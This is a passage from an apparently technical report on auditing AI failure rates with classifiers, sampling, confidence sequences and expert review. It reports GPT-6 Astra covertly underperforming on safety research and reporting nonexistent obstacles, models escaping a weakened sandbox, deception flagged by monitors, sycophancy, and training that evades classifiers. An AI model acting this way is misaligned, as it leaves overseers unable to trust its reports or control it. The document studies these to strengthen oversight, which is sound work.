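*Clopper–Pearson limits*, which use exact binomial probabilities, avoid this. The upper limit is the highest failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For 15 checks with no failures, it is 18%, which is uninformative but correct. In the audit of 200 outputs, an exact test would pass a system if it had at most 12 failures, and the chance of a wrong pass would be 3.2%. Feng and colleagues suggest such limits as a future improvement to their method.

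### Proving a rate below 1 in 1,000

By the rule of three, a direct audit needs 2,995 clean checks to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the auditor also uses a classifier that flags 1% of outputs, without assuming anything about how many failures it catches. All the failures could then be among the other 99%, so the auditor has to show that unflagged outputs fail less than about 1.01 times in 1,000, which takes 2,965 clean checks. The flagged outputs need another 30. The total is still 2,995, so using the classifier doesn't reduce the sample size.

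Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no audit design can avoid this. They study filters such as those used in legal discovery, where software selects documents for lawyers to read and nobody reads the rest. A safety classifier has the same structure, with unflagged outputs in place of unread documents. They show that labels from the selected items cannot usefully limit how much the filter missed, because those labels would be the same even if every other item were relevant.

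They also prove a minimum for the number of checks outside the selected set. The argument runs as follows.

1. Take a pool of N₀ unflagged outputs without any failures. A useful audit should usually pass it.
2. Turn m randomly chosen outputs in the pool into failures. Unless the auditor happens to check one of them, the results are the same as before and the pool passes again.
3. An auditor who checks t outputs finds one of the failures with a probability of at most m × t/N₀. To keep wrong passes rare, t has to grow in proportion to N₀/m.

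This holds even if the auditor chooses each check based on earlier results and labels every flagged output. Suppose 990,000 of a million outputs are unflagged. To rule out 1,000 or more missed failures while passing a clean pool 95% of the time, the auditor must check at least about 890 unflagged outputs on average. Simple random checking takes about 2,960, so a better design could reduce the number of checks by a factor of at most about 3.3.

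An assumption about the classifier changes the calculation completely. Suppose the auditor assumes that its sensitivity is at least 90%. If the system failed 1 time in 1,000, the classifier would catch at least 0.9 failures per 1,000 outputs. It flags 10 outputs per 1,000, so at least 9% of flagged outputs would be failures. The number of clean checks needed to rule that out is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.91 ≈ 31.8.

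So 32 clean checks of flagged outputs suffice. They cost $640, plus $64 for the roughly 3,200 labels needed to find them, compared with $59,900 for the direct audit. The auditor also has to know the share of outputs that are flagged. An estimate from 10,000 labels would be uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points either way, and if the share is 1.2%, the number of checks rises to 39.

The auditor can also accept some failures. A system that fails only 1 time in 10,000 would get through 32 checks without a failure about 75% of the time. If the auditor plans 51 checks and accepts up to one failure, the chance of wrongly passing a system is still capped at 5%, and the same system passes 92% of the time.

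Nearly all of this saving comes from the assumption, and the 32 checks do nothing to test it. Here is how the chance of wrongly passing a system at the limit depends on the true sensitivity:

| True sensitivity | Failure rate among flagged outputs | Chance that 32 checks are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 1% | 72% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

Feng and colleagues tried a milder version of the same idea, in which the auditor sets a plausible range for the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Good systems then passed more often, especially with fewer than 50 checks. They warn that wrong passes can exceed the cap if the true values lie outside the range.

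### Showing that the classifier catches failures

The most direct way to test sensitivity is with *planted failures*, known failures that the auditor mixes in with the other outputs before the classifier labels them. If the classifier flags all 29 planted failures in a test, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of failures of that kind.

Combining this with the checks on flagged outputs gives the auditor two chances to be wrong. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the auditor can allow 2.5% for each part, which requires 36 planted failures, all caught, and 40 clean checks. At $20 each, these cost $1,520. The classifier's sensitivity has to be considerably higher than 90% for it to be likely to flag all 36 planted failures. A classifier with a sensitivity of 95% would do so only 16% of the time, and one with 99% would do so 70% of the time.

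Such a test measures sensitivity to the planted failures, which may be easier to spot than the system's own. An expert asked to write dangerous medical advice will probably write something blatant, whereas the system may recommend a wrong but plausible dose. Sensitivity can also drop after the test if developers train the system against the classifier. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a related design that audits known relevant items together with independently generated variants. Its certificates bound how often such items or variants escape detection, but only for the kinds of variation the auditor declared in advance. Real failures from earlier audits or user reports make better test cases than invented ones, although using those the classifier found would overstate its sensitivity.

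The alternative is to estimate sensitivity from the system's own outputs, by checking both flagged and unflagged ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to turn the two samples into a certificate for *recall*, the usual name for sensitivity in document search. The auditor takes a lower confidence limit for the failure rate among flagged outputs and an upper one for the rate among unflagged outputs. After multiplying each by its group's share of all outputs, the guaranteed recall is

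caught failures (lower limit) / [ caught failures (lower limit) + missed failures (upper limit) ].

When failures are rare, this guarantee is weak. Take the system from the previous section that fails 1 time in 1,000, with a classifier that flags 1.1% of outputs. If the auditor finds 41 failures in 500 flagged outputs and none in 3,000 unflagged ones, the certificate guarantees a recall of only about 35%. To guarantee 90%, the auditor would need to check roughly 51,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures, which would cost more than $1 million.

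The reason is that recall depends on the share of all failures that are missed, and a small number of misses can still be a large share. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all items. This guarantees only that recall is at least 50%.

For a rare failure, proving the classifier's sensitivity on the system's own outputs takes much more auditing than certifying the failure rate directly. Proving sensitivity can still make sense if the auditor will reuse the result many times, or can measure sensitivity on a similar system that fails more often. In both cases, the auditor must again assume that the classifier performs as well on the system under audit as it did on the system where its sensitivity was measured.

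All of these certificates also require the auditor to fix the classifier and the audit rule before seeing the results. If a system fails and its developers use the failures found to repair it, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari would count those checks as design data, and the next audit needs new ones. They point out that even a pass or fail result alone carries information. New checks don't fully solve the problem of repeated attempts, because a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each audit and therefore a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Dividing the 5% equally among ten planned attempts keeps the total within the cap, but each attempt then needs 5,296 clean checks instead of 2,995.

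### Stopping early

An auditor who receives results one at a time will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary tests don't allow this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps recalculating the test after each result is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

Tests that remain valid at any stopping time work like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each check, bets part of it that the output will be good. The odds are fair for a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, so the auditor cannot expect to make money if the rate is at or above the limit. In that case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by *Ville's inequality*. The auditor can therefore pass the system whenever the money reaches $20, and a system at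 or above the limit will have at most a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the auditor bets as if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. Each good output multiplies the money by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of about 0.09%. Each failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, a loss of 90%. Without any failures, the auditor reaches $20 after 3,327 checks, 11% more than a direct audit of fixed size needs. If one output fails, reaching $20 takes 5,884 good outputs, compared with about 4,740 checks for an audit that planned for one failure from the start. In return for the extra checks, the auditor can look at the results at any time and continue after an unexpected failure.

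Running such a game against every possible failure rate at once gives a *confidence sequence*. After each check, the auditor discards the rates that the bets have won enough money against, and the remaining rates form the interval. With 95% confidence, the true rate stays inside the interval throughout the audit, however long it runs.

In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) use confidence sequences to estimate what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. Their *risk-limiting financial audit* continues until the confidence interval for that fraction is narrower than a chosen width. They assume the auditor has an AI system that predicts which transactions are wrong, but whose accuracy on a new company is unknown.

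Their solution resembles tuned prediction-powered inference, but it sets the weight on the predictions using only earlier checks. The interval is valid no matter how poor the predictions are. In simulations with 200 transactions, audits ended sooner when the predictions matched the truth more closely, and the method gradually stopped relying on predictions that were unrelated to the truth.

The approach extends earlier work on election audits. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), errors in financial and electoral audits are usually zero or small but can be large, so approximations that assume a particular distribution can be very inaccurate. Safety audits with unequal checking rates have the same problem, because the occasional unflagged failure has a weight of 34.

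*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method that combines confidence sequences with the unequal checking rates of the previous section. ATLAS divides the items into strata and predicts the error rate in each from the checks so far. It then directs more checks to large strata with uncertain results. The test datasets included 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, and the others covered image classification and recognizing names in text. The table shows the median number of expert checks needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, at 95.5% confidence.

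| Method | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS with random checking | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, adjusted by predictions | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Standard interval, fixed size | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |
| Serfling's interval, fixed size | 4,154 | 4,332 | 4,112 | 4,670 |

The standard interval relies on the normal approximation, and here the researchers gave it the true variance, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Serfling's interval needs neither, but the auditor must choose the sample size in advance. ATLAS lets the auditor stop early, and it needed about a seventh as many checks as Serfling's interval on the Kenyan data. The method of Shekhar and colleagues had a lower median number of checks on CleanCoNLL, but a quarter of its runs hadn't finished after 5,000 checks.

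Choosing what to check accounts for a modest part of the gain. It needed 26% fewer checks than random checking on the Kenyan data, 19% fewer on CIFAR-10N, 9% fewer on ReImageNet and 4% fewer on CleanCoNLL. Lin and colleagues explain that the benefit depends on how much the strata differ and is small for uniform data. They also treat the experts' labels as correct.

A margin of two percentage points is far too wide for a rare failure, and betting methods have particular difficulty with rare failures. The auditor has to keep each bet small enough that the worst possible result can't push the money below zero. When unflagged outputs are checked less often, an unflagged failure carries a large weight, so every bet has to be tiny. Shekhar and colleagues' method of sampling in proportion to predicted error had a similar problem on the Kenyan data, where it typically hadn't finished after 5,000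 checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound also covers audits that can stop at any time, so early stopping doesn't remove the need to check unflagged outputs.

Early stopping helps more when the auditor is trying to show that a system is bad. Zhou and colleagues study audits in which the auditor searches for weaknesses and chooses each test case based on earlier results. Because the auditor seeks out hard cases, the results cannot be used to estimate the average failure rate. They instead test two opposing hypotheses. The *model's null* is that the system meets a set standard on every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of the inputs (5% in their experiments). The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search will find a subgroup on which the system falls below that standard. Rejecting the model's null is evidence of a weakness, and rejecting the auditor's null means that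 the system has passed this audit.

An auditor can sometimes prove a weakness with few checks. In an experiment with simulated errors on chemistry questions, an auditor who knew where the errors were could reject the null hypothesis for the model after only 15 to 25 checks. This can also be true when the limit is strict. If the auditor suspects that a subgroup fails 10% of the time, a single failure in the first 16 checks is enough to reject the claim that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

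Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass must take longer. The auditor must set a budget of checks for the search, and the probability that a valid test passes a sound system before the budget runs out cannot exceed the capped error rate. Even then, a pass shows that the system has no failing subgroup only if the auditor's search would eventually have found one. In the researchers' experiments, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failing subgroup. An auditor who learned from earlier results did much better. A language-model pipeline for reading clinical notes agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The learning auditor concentrated on the pipeline's weak categories without being told what the categories were.

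## Applying the method to AI systems: what is sampled and how far the gold standard can be trusted

An estimated failure rate or a certificate applies only to the kind of outputs the auditor sampled. The auditor therefore has to decide which outputs belong to the population, what counts as one output, and whose judgement determines whether an output broke the rule. Any of these choices can change the result by far more than the sampling error.

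### Which outputs to sample

Real traffic is the obvious population to sample, because a random sample of it shows how often users meet a failure. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a published report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a random sample of responses from early trials with real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common among free users than with GPT-4o, the previous model, and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell by 64%. The test predicted the improvement fairly well, but such a score doesn't show how common sycophancy is in real use.

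A new model has no real traffic before release, so to estimate rates, developers can *replay* old conversations by removing the last reply and having the new model write another. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), researchers replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and a classifier labelled the new replies. They estimated that the classifier would mark 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns, or about 1 in 1,800, as possible violations of the harassment policy. OpenAI expects lower rates in practice because the replay leaves out its other safeguards.

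Replay can be tested by having the old model answer its own old conversations again, which should leave the failure rate the same. OpenAI found that the rate often changed, and warns that some of its estimates have significant biases. An auditor could use the change in the old model's rate to adjust the new model's rate, but would have to assume that replay distorts both models equally. Double sampling can't remove this bias, since the experts would be checking the same replayed outputs as the classifier.

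Test prompts are even further from ordinary use. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The automated grader judged 17.8% of the responses in the harassment category unsafe, more than 300 times the rate in replayed traffic. Both rates can be right, because they describe different sets of conversations. Such hard prompts are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but a certificate based on them would cover only prompts of that kind.

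OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a fourth source of outputs: AI agents that search for misbehaviour by changing a task, watching how the model responds and adapting the next attempt. They can find failures that are too rare to turn up in a sample of traffic. As with the adaptive audits in the previous section, the share of attempts that succeed isn't a failure rate for any population. (Replays, test prompts and agent searches also share the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.)

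### What counts as one output

An auditor of a chatbot can count individual factual claims, responses or whole conversations, and the choice can change the conclusion. In conversations that users had reported for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

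Converting a failure rate per response into a rate per conversation requires knowing how the failures cluster. Suppose 1% of responses break a rule and every conversation has 20 responses. About 18% of conversations contain at least one failure if failures occur independently, but only 1% do if all the failures are in conversations where every response fails. A limit of "1 in 100" is therefore ambiguous without a unit, such as responses or conversations.

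For an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by using tools, the natural unit to sample is often the whole run, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a violation. Developers don't always test whole runs. OpenAI's replays for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) kept the earlier part of each coding session fixed and had the new model produce only the final turn, so they could not reveal a violation that the model would have built up over several of its own turns.

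The unit also has to be something that both the classifier and the expert can judge. These are plausible pairings for three common properties:

| Property | Classifier | Gold-standard check |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Language model that compares the response with a written policy | Policy specialist who reads the response in its conversation |
| Deception | Monitor that reads the model's reasoning and its reply | Investigator who compares the model's claims with a log of what it did |
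| Unauthorised actions | Monitor that reads the reasoning and tool use in a whole run | Engineer who compares the run with the user's instructions and permissions |

In an artificial environment, the gold-standard check can take little effort and be nearly exact, but no comparable check exists for most real traffic. For one sabotage test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rebuilt some of its internal services in isolation and had a program inspect them afterwards to see whether the sabotage had worked.

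Experts often need more evidence than the classifier had. In another GPT-6 Astra test, a monitor judged whether the model had obtained the user's consent before acting. OpenAI's staff reviewed the monitor's apparent misses and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the "true" answers. In some cases the model relied on approval in a later message that the monitor wasn't given.

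Some failures are hard to recognise in a single output. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report on sessions in which the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The monitors did not flag this as misbehaviour. To test whether the model was covertly underperforming, the researchers wrote matched coding tasks, with instructions that presented one version as safety research and the other as capabilities work. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An expert reading one poor run would struggle to tell covert underperformance from ordinary difficulty, so an audit for this failure has to sample pairs of matched tasks.

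### Several checks from one conversation

Checking several responses from the same conversation saves reading time, but the results are not independent. A user who gets one piece of dangerous medical advice is probably asking about something the model handles badly, so the next response is more likely to fail too.

The correction for prompts written from one template applies here as well. Suppose experts check all five responses in each of 100 conversations, and the correlation between results from the same conversation is 0.3. The variance is larger than for independent checks by a factor of

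1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2,

so the 500 checks carry as much information as 500/2.2, or about 227, independent ones. At a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points instead of 0.97. The estimate itself is still unbiased if the conversations have equal lengths, but an interval that ignores the clustering is about a third too narrow.

To get a valid confidence interval, the auditor treats each conversation as one observation. In double sampling, the auditor takes the difference between each checked result and the failure rate expected from its label, averages these differences within each conversation, and computes the variance from the averages. If the classifier's labels already account for variation in failure rates between conversations, the remaining differences within a conversation may be only weakly correlated, and clustering then adds less to the variance. The auditor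 may need to make the same correction at a higher level, for example if one business customer's instructions shape thousands of conversations.

Checking more than one response per conversation can still be worthwhile. Suppose $15 of the $20 for a check pays for reading the conversation and $5 for judging a response. With a correlation of 0.3, these designs all match the precision of 475 independent checks:

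| Responses checked per conversation | Conversations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | $9,500 |
| 2 | 309 | $7,725 |
| 3 | 254 | $7,620 |
| 5 | 209 | $8,360 |

Two or three responses per conversation is the best choice here. Beyond that, the extra judgements mostly repeat what the auditor already knows.

Running a classifier repeatedly on the same items also makes a sample look larger than it is. To test a monitor for misbehaving coding agents, OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as serious violations, and reported a recall (sensitivity) of 97.6%. The 210 results come from only 21 transcripts. Even if the monitor had flagged every transcript every time, the 95% lower confidence limit for the share of such transcripts it catches would be 87%.

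### A worked case: the GPT-5 deception monitor

Unusually, the GPT-5 card gives most of the figures needed for a correction. OpenAI used a monitor to read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and about 4.8% from the older model o3. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's recall at 84% and its *precision* at 81%, meaning that 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive.

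Multiplying the flag rate by the precision gives the share of responses that are both flagged and deceptive. Dividing by the recall then adds the deceptive responses that the monitor missed:

corrected rate = flag rate × precision / recall.

For gpt-5-thinking this is 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%, and for o3 it is about 4.6%. The correction is small because the errors nearly cancel. For gpt-5-thinking, false alarms add 0.4 percentage points to the 2.1% figure, and missed cases remove 0.3.

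These corrected rates depend on the monitor's precision being the same in real traffic as in the validation set, which is doubtful. Precision changes with the share of deceptive conversations, and OpenAI doesn't give that share for the validation set. If half the conversations in it were deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 20% of the others for its precision to be 81%. In real use it flagged 2.1% of all responses, so its false-positive rate there can't be much above 2%. Either deceptive conversations were a small minority of the validation set, or the honest ones were much harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

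The choice affects the result. If 5% of the validation set was deceptive and the monitor's error rates carry over to real traffic, the false-positive rate is 1.04% and the corrected rate for gpt-5-thinking is 1.3% instead of 2.0%.

The comparison between models is also less certain than it looks. Applying the same precision to both models makes the ratio of their estimated deception rates equal to the ratio of their raw flag rates, 2.3 to 1. But if the monitor wrongly flags the same share of honest responses from each model, its precision must be higher for o3, because o3 deceives more often. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which fits the estimated deception rate of 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking, o3's estimated deception rate would be 5.3% and the ratio 2.6 to 1. Checking outputs from each model would settle this.

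Calculating an interval also requires knowing how many responses the monitor read, how many conversations were in the validation set, how OpenAI chose them, and who decided which were deceptive. If the validation set had been a random sample of 5,000 production responses, about 100 of them deceptive, the 95% interval for gpt-5-thinking would run from roughly 1.8% to 2.2%. With 500 responses, it would run from about 1.3% to 2.7%. OpenAI could have avoided the problem of precision by having people check a random sample of flagged production responses and another of unflagged ones. Tenenbein's formula would then give the rate directly.

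The result would still mix trivial and serious cases. OpenAI notes that the monitor's error rates combine many types of deception, some of them minor. A monitor that catches 84% of all deception could catch a much larger or smaller share of the kind an auditor worries about most.

### What later system cards report

OpenAI's later cards contain larger samples and rarer failures, but they still give flag rates, and the evidence about the classifiers' errors is uneven. For coding agents, the monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

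| Model | Population | Share flagged | Evidence on the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Conversations representative of real use | 2.1% for deception | Precision 81%, recall 84%, number of cases not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Replayed chats | 0.056% for harassment | Warning that some estimates are significantly biased |
| GPT-5.5 | Replayed internal coding sessions | 0.01% at severity 3 | Recall 97.6% on 21 transcripts and 69% on 63 borderline ones |
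| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 replayed internal coding tasks | 0.063% at severity 3 or above | No error rates for these tasks |

The GPT-6 Astra result is a good test of how much we can conclude from raw flags. On the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor raised 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, a 53% reduction. If the tasks are roughly independent, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

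Small errors in the monitor could change the estimated reduction a lot. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 task in 2,000, about 27 of each model's flags would be false alarms. That would leave 7 real violations for GPT-6 Astra and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 85%. But if the monitor were a little under half as likely to catch GPT-6 Astra's violations as GPT-5.6 Sol's, there would be no improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, so the auditor can't assume the monitor catches both models' violations equally well.

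At the running example's price, experts could check all 107 flagged runs for $2,140, which would largely establish how many were false alarms. Measuring missed violations is much harder, because showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged tasks contain a serious violation would take 2,995 checks that all find none. Even then, the monitor could have missed more violations than it found.

A human check can show that a published score is misleading. GPT-5.5's safety score for hateful content was 0.868, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing hateful content, which its policy allows. An auditor who relied on the grader would have counted these false alarms as failures and wrongly reported a decline in safety.

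The monitor for coding agents also shows why one recall figure isn't enough. To simulate a type of misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated, OpenAI removed the description of a known type from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor. It still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed most of these cases. A double-sampling audit would need to check some transcripts at every severity level, including 0.

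Published results for Anthropic's newest models come from a different kind of population. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

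The fall from 39% is clearly real for scenarios of this kind. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be due to chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 0.4 points. None of these rates estimates how often the models leave a sandbox in ordinary work, where few tasks require it, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.063% to rank the companies.

### When the reviewers are wrong

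All the estimators so far treat the expert's verdict as the truth. If experts make mistakes, the estimators still estimate the rate that experts would report after checking everything, which may differ from the true rate.

For rare failures, that rate can be far from the truth. Suppose 1% of outputs break the rule, and reviewers catch 95% of failures and correctly clear 98% of good outputs. They would report

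0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0293,

or 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. About two thirds of the failures they report would be good outputs. More checks, or a better classifier, would only narrow the interval around 2.9%.

Reviewers' mistakes also distort the measured quality of the classifier. Against these reviewers' labels, a perfect classifier would seem to catch only 32% of failures, and its K would be 0.30. It could save at most 30% of the checks under uniform random checking, and an auditor might reject it as inaccurate even though it is more accurate than the reviewers.

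If reviewers wrongly report 2% of good outputs as failures, they would report about 60 failures in 2,995 outputs from a perfect system, so no system could earn a certificate that requires zero reported failures. Missed failures make the certificate too easy to earn. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, a system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 22% chance of passing instead of 5%. To bring that chance back down to 5%, the auditor would need to check about 5,990 outputs with no reported failures.

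False alarms take fewer extra checks to fix than missed failures. In the example with a 1% failure rate, the auditor could send every reported failure to a second reviewer and count it only if both agree. If their mistakes are independent, the reported rate falls from 2.9% to 0.94%, and the second reviews add only about 3% to the number of checks. Having three people review every output and taking the majority verdict would give 1.1%, but would triple the number of checks.

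Reviewers' mistakes are often correlated, because an ambiguous policy misleads everyone who reads it. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the reported rate is still 1.9%. A clearer policy might then help more than extra reviewers.

### Checking the auditors

Financial audits have the same problem, because auditors can make mistakes. In 2003, Raats and Moors studied audits in which an expert rechecks part of the auditor's sample. This is double sampling again, with the auditor in place of the classifier. An AI audit could add this kind of recheck as a third layer, so that a classifier labels many outputs, ordinary reviewers check some of them, and a senior panel rechecks some of the reviews.

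Suppose reviewers with the error rates above check 3,000 outputs. They would report about 88 failures, and the panel can recheck all of them. The reviewers would also miss one or two failures among the 2,912 outputs they cleared. If the panel rechecks 300 of those, it will probably find nothing, and the 95% upper limit for missed failures will be about 1% of cleared outputs, which is as large as the failure rate itself. As with classifiers, testing for misses with planted failures takes less work.

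If no verdict counts as final, the auditor has two fallible classifiers and no gold standard. Agreement between them is weak evidence that they are correct, since two copies of the running example's classifier would agree on every output, including the ones they misclassify, and both would flag 9.25% of outputs.

Two yes-or-no labels sort the outputs into four groups whose shares must add up to one, so the data provide only three independent numbers. The auditor needs to estimate five: the failure rate and each classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Using two sets of outputs with different failure rates gives six numbers for six unknowns, but only if each classifier has the same error rates on both sets and the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. Language models trained on similar data, or a model and the reviewers who helped to train it, are unlikely to make independent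 mistakes.

A second classifier is much more useful alongside gold-standard checks. Tenenbein's formula extends easily to two classifiers, with a separate failure rate for each of the four combinations of labels. If the running example had two equally good classifiers with independent errors, K would rise from 0.41 to 0.77, and the minimum number of checks for a one-point standard error would fall from 281 to about 110. If their errors were identical, the second classifier would not reduce the number of checks, but the estimate would still be valid.

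### When experts disagree

For some properties, it is unclear whether the human verdict is better than the classifier's. To measure factual errors in GPT-5's answers, OpenAI used a language model with web access to grade the claims in them, and had people check the same claims independently. The model and the people agreed on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements, they found that the model tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

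An auditor who treated those human labels as the gold standard would have adjusted the grader's results towards a worse answer. Examining the disagreements is sensible, but it can't reveal mistakes that the grader and the people both made. To find those, someone would also have to recheck a random sample of the claims on which they agreed.

Open-ended work can be even harder to judge. Suppose experts label the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs, a model matches 60% of their labels, and other experts match 77%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the model would run from about 50% to 70%, so its result would be barely distinguishable from guessing.

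The agreement among the experts would matter more for auditing, because it limits how accurate a gold standard could be. If the labels are as fallible as the people trying to match them, and their errors are independent, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. Reviewers with that accuracy would report a failure rate of about 17% for a system that fails 5% of the time.

Sometimes no right answer exists apart from the experts' judgments, and the auditor has to define the failure rate in terms of those judgments. One definition is the share of qualified experts who would call an output a failure, averaged over all outputs. A single verdict from a randomly chosen expert is an unbiased estimate of that share, so the auditor can spend the whole budget on checking different outputs once each. Another definition counts an output as a failure only if most experts would reject it,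 so the auditor needs several verdicts on each doubtful output. If a tenth of the outputs would each be rejected by 30% of experts, and the rest by none, the failure rate is 3% by the first definition and zero by the second.

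## What happens when the classifier is gamed

The earlier sections mostly treated the classifier's error rates as stable, but training can change them. If a developer penalises a system for flagged outputs, the system can avoid the penalty by breaking the rule less often or by breaking it in ways the classifier misses, and both earn the same score. *Gaming* here means any change, intended or not, that makes the classifier's results look better than the system's actual behaviour.

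Gaming can make an audit's result invalid, either by biasing the estimate or by causing a certificate to pass bad systems more often than its stated error rate allows. It can also leave the result valid but make the classifier's labels less informative, so the audit needs more gold-standard checks. An auditor who borrows error rates from an earlier audit risks an invalid result, while running new gold-standard checks on a random sample of the current system's outputs mostly limits the harm to the need for extra checks.

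### The running example after training

Suppose the developer trains the system in the running example against the classifier. True failures rise from 5% to 10% of outputs, and the classifier now catches 30% of them instead of 90%. It still wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. On average, 100,000 outputs would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
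| Good outputs | 4,500 | 85,500 | 90,000 |
| All outputs | 7,500 | 92,500 | 100,000 |

The system has become twice as bad, yet the flag rate has fallen from 9.25% to 7.5%. What the auditor reports depends on where the error rates come from:

| Method | Average result before training | Average result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | 9.25% | 7.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction with the old sensitivity and specificity | 5% | 2.9% |
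| Tenenbein's formula with the old failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs | 5% | 4.2% |
| Tenenbein's formula with new random checks | 5% | 10% |

The first three methods all show an improvement. More labels would make the estimates look more precise without correcting the error. With 100,000 labels, the 95% interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate would run from about 2.7% to 3.1% if the old error rates were treated as exact. At a sensitivity of 30%, the 32-check certificate described earlier would have a 38% chance of passing a system exactly at its limit, instead of 5%.

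With new random checks, the estimate still centres on 10%, but K falls from 0.41 to 0.08. If the auditor keeps the original design of 288 checks and 7,580 labels, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points instead of 1, and a typical 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 13.3%. This interval is wide, but it excludes the old failure rate of 5%.

Getting back to a standard error of one point would take 900 direct checks without the classifier, costing $18,000, or about 835 checks and 7,840 labels with it, costing $16,860. The classifier now saves 6% instead of 38%. Gaming isn't the only reason for the higher cost, since even without a classifier, a 10% failure rate takes more checks than a 5% rate to measure with the same standard error.

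Gaming reduces precision more in audits that check flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates. The Neyman design for the running example used 134 checks, with only about 79 on unflagged outputs because the auditor expected hardly any failures there. After training, 7.6% of unflagged outputs are failures. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises from 1 point to 2.8. The auditor would at least notice the problem, because the 79 checks would find about six failures when the old error rates implied fewer than one.

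When failures are rare, the auditor may not notice that the classifier's sensitivity has dropped. In the earlier audit of a system that fails 1 time in 1,000, if sensitivity fell from 90% to 30%, the auditor would still find no failures in the unflagged checks 36% of the time. In those cases, the estimated failure rate would be about 0.03%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

### Why an old test set can hide the change

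A classifier's sensitivity can fall without any change to the classifier if training shifts the mix of failures toward those it rarely catches. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones. Before training, 4.67% of outputs are blatant failures and 0.33% are subtle ones, so overall sensitivity is 90%. Training then cuts blatant failures to 1.33% of outputs and raises subtle ones to 8.67%, which lowers overall sensitivity to 30%.

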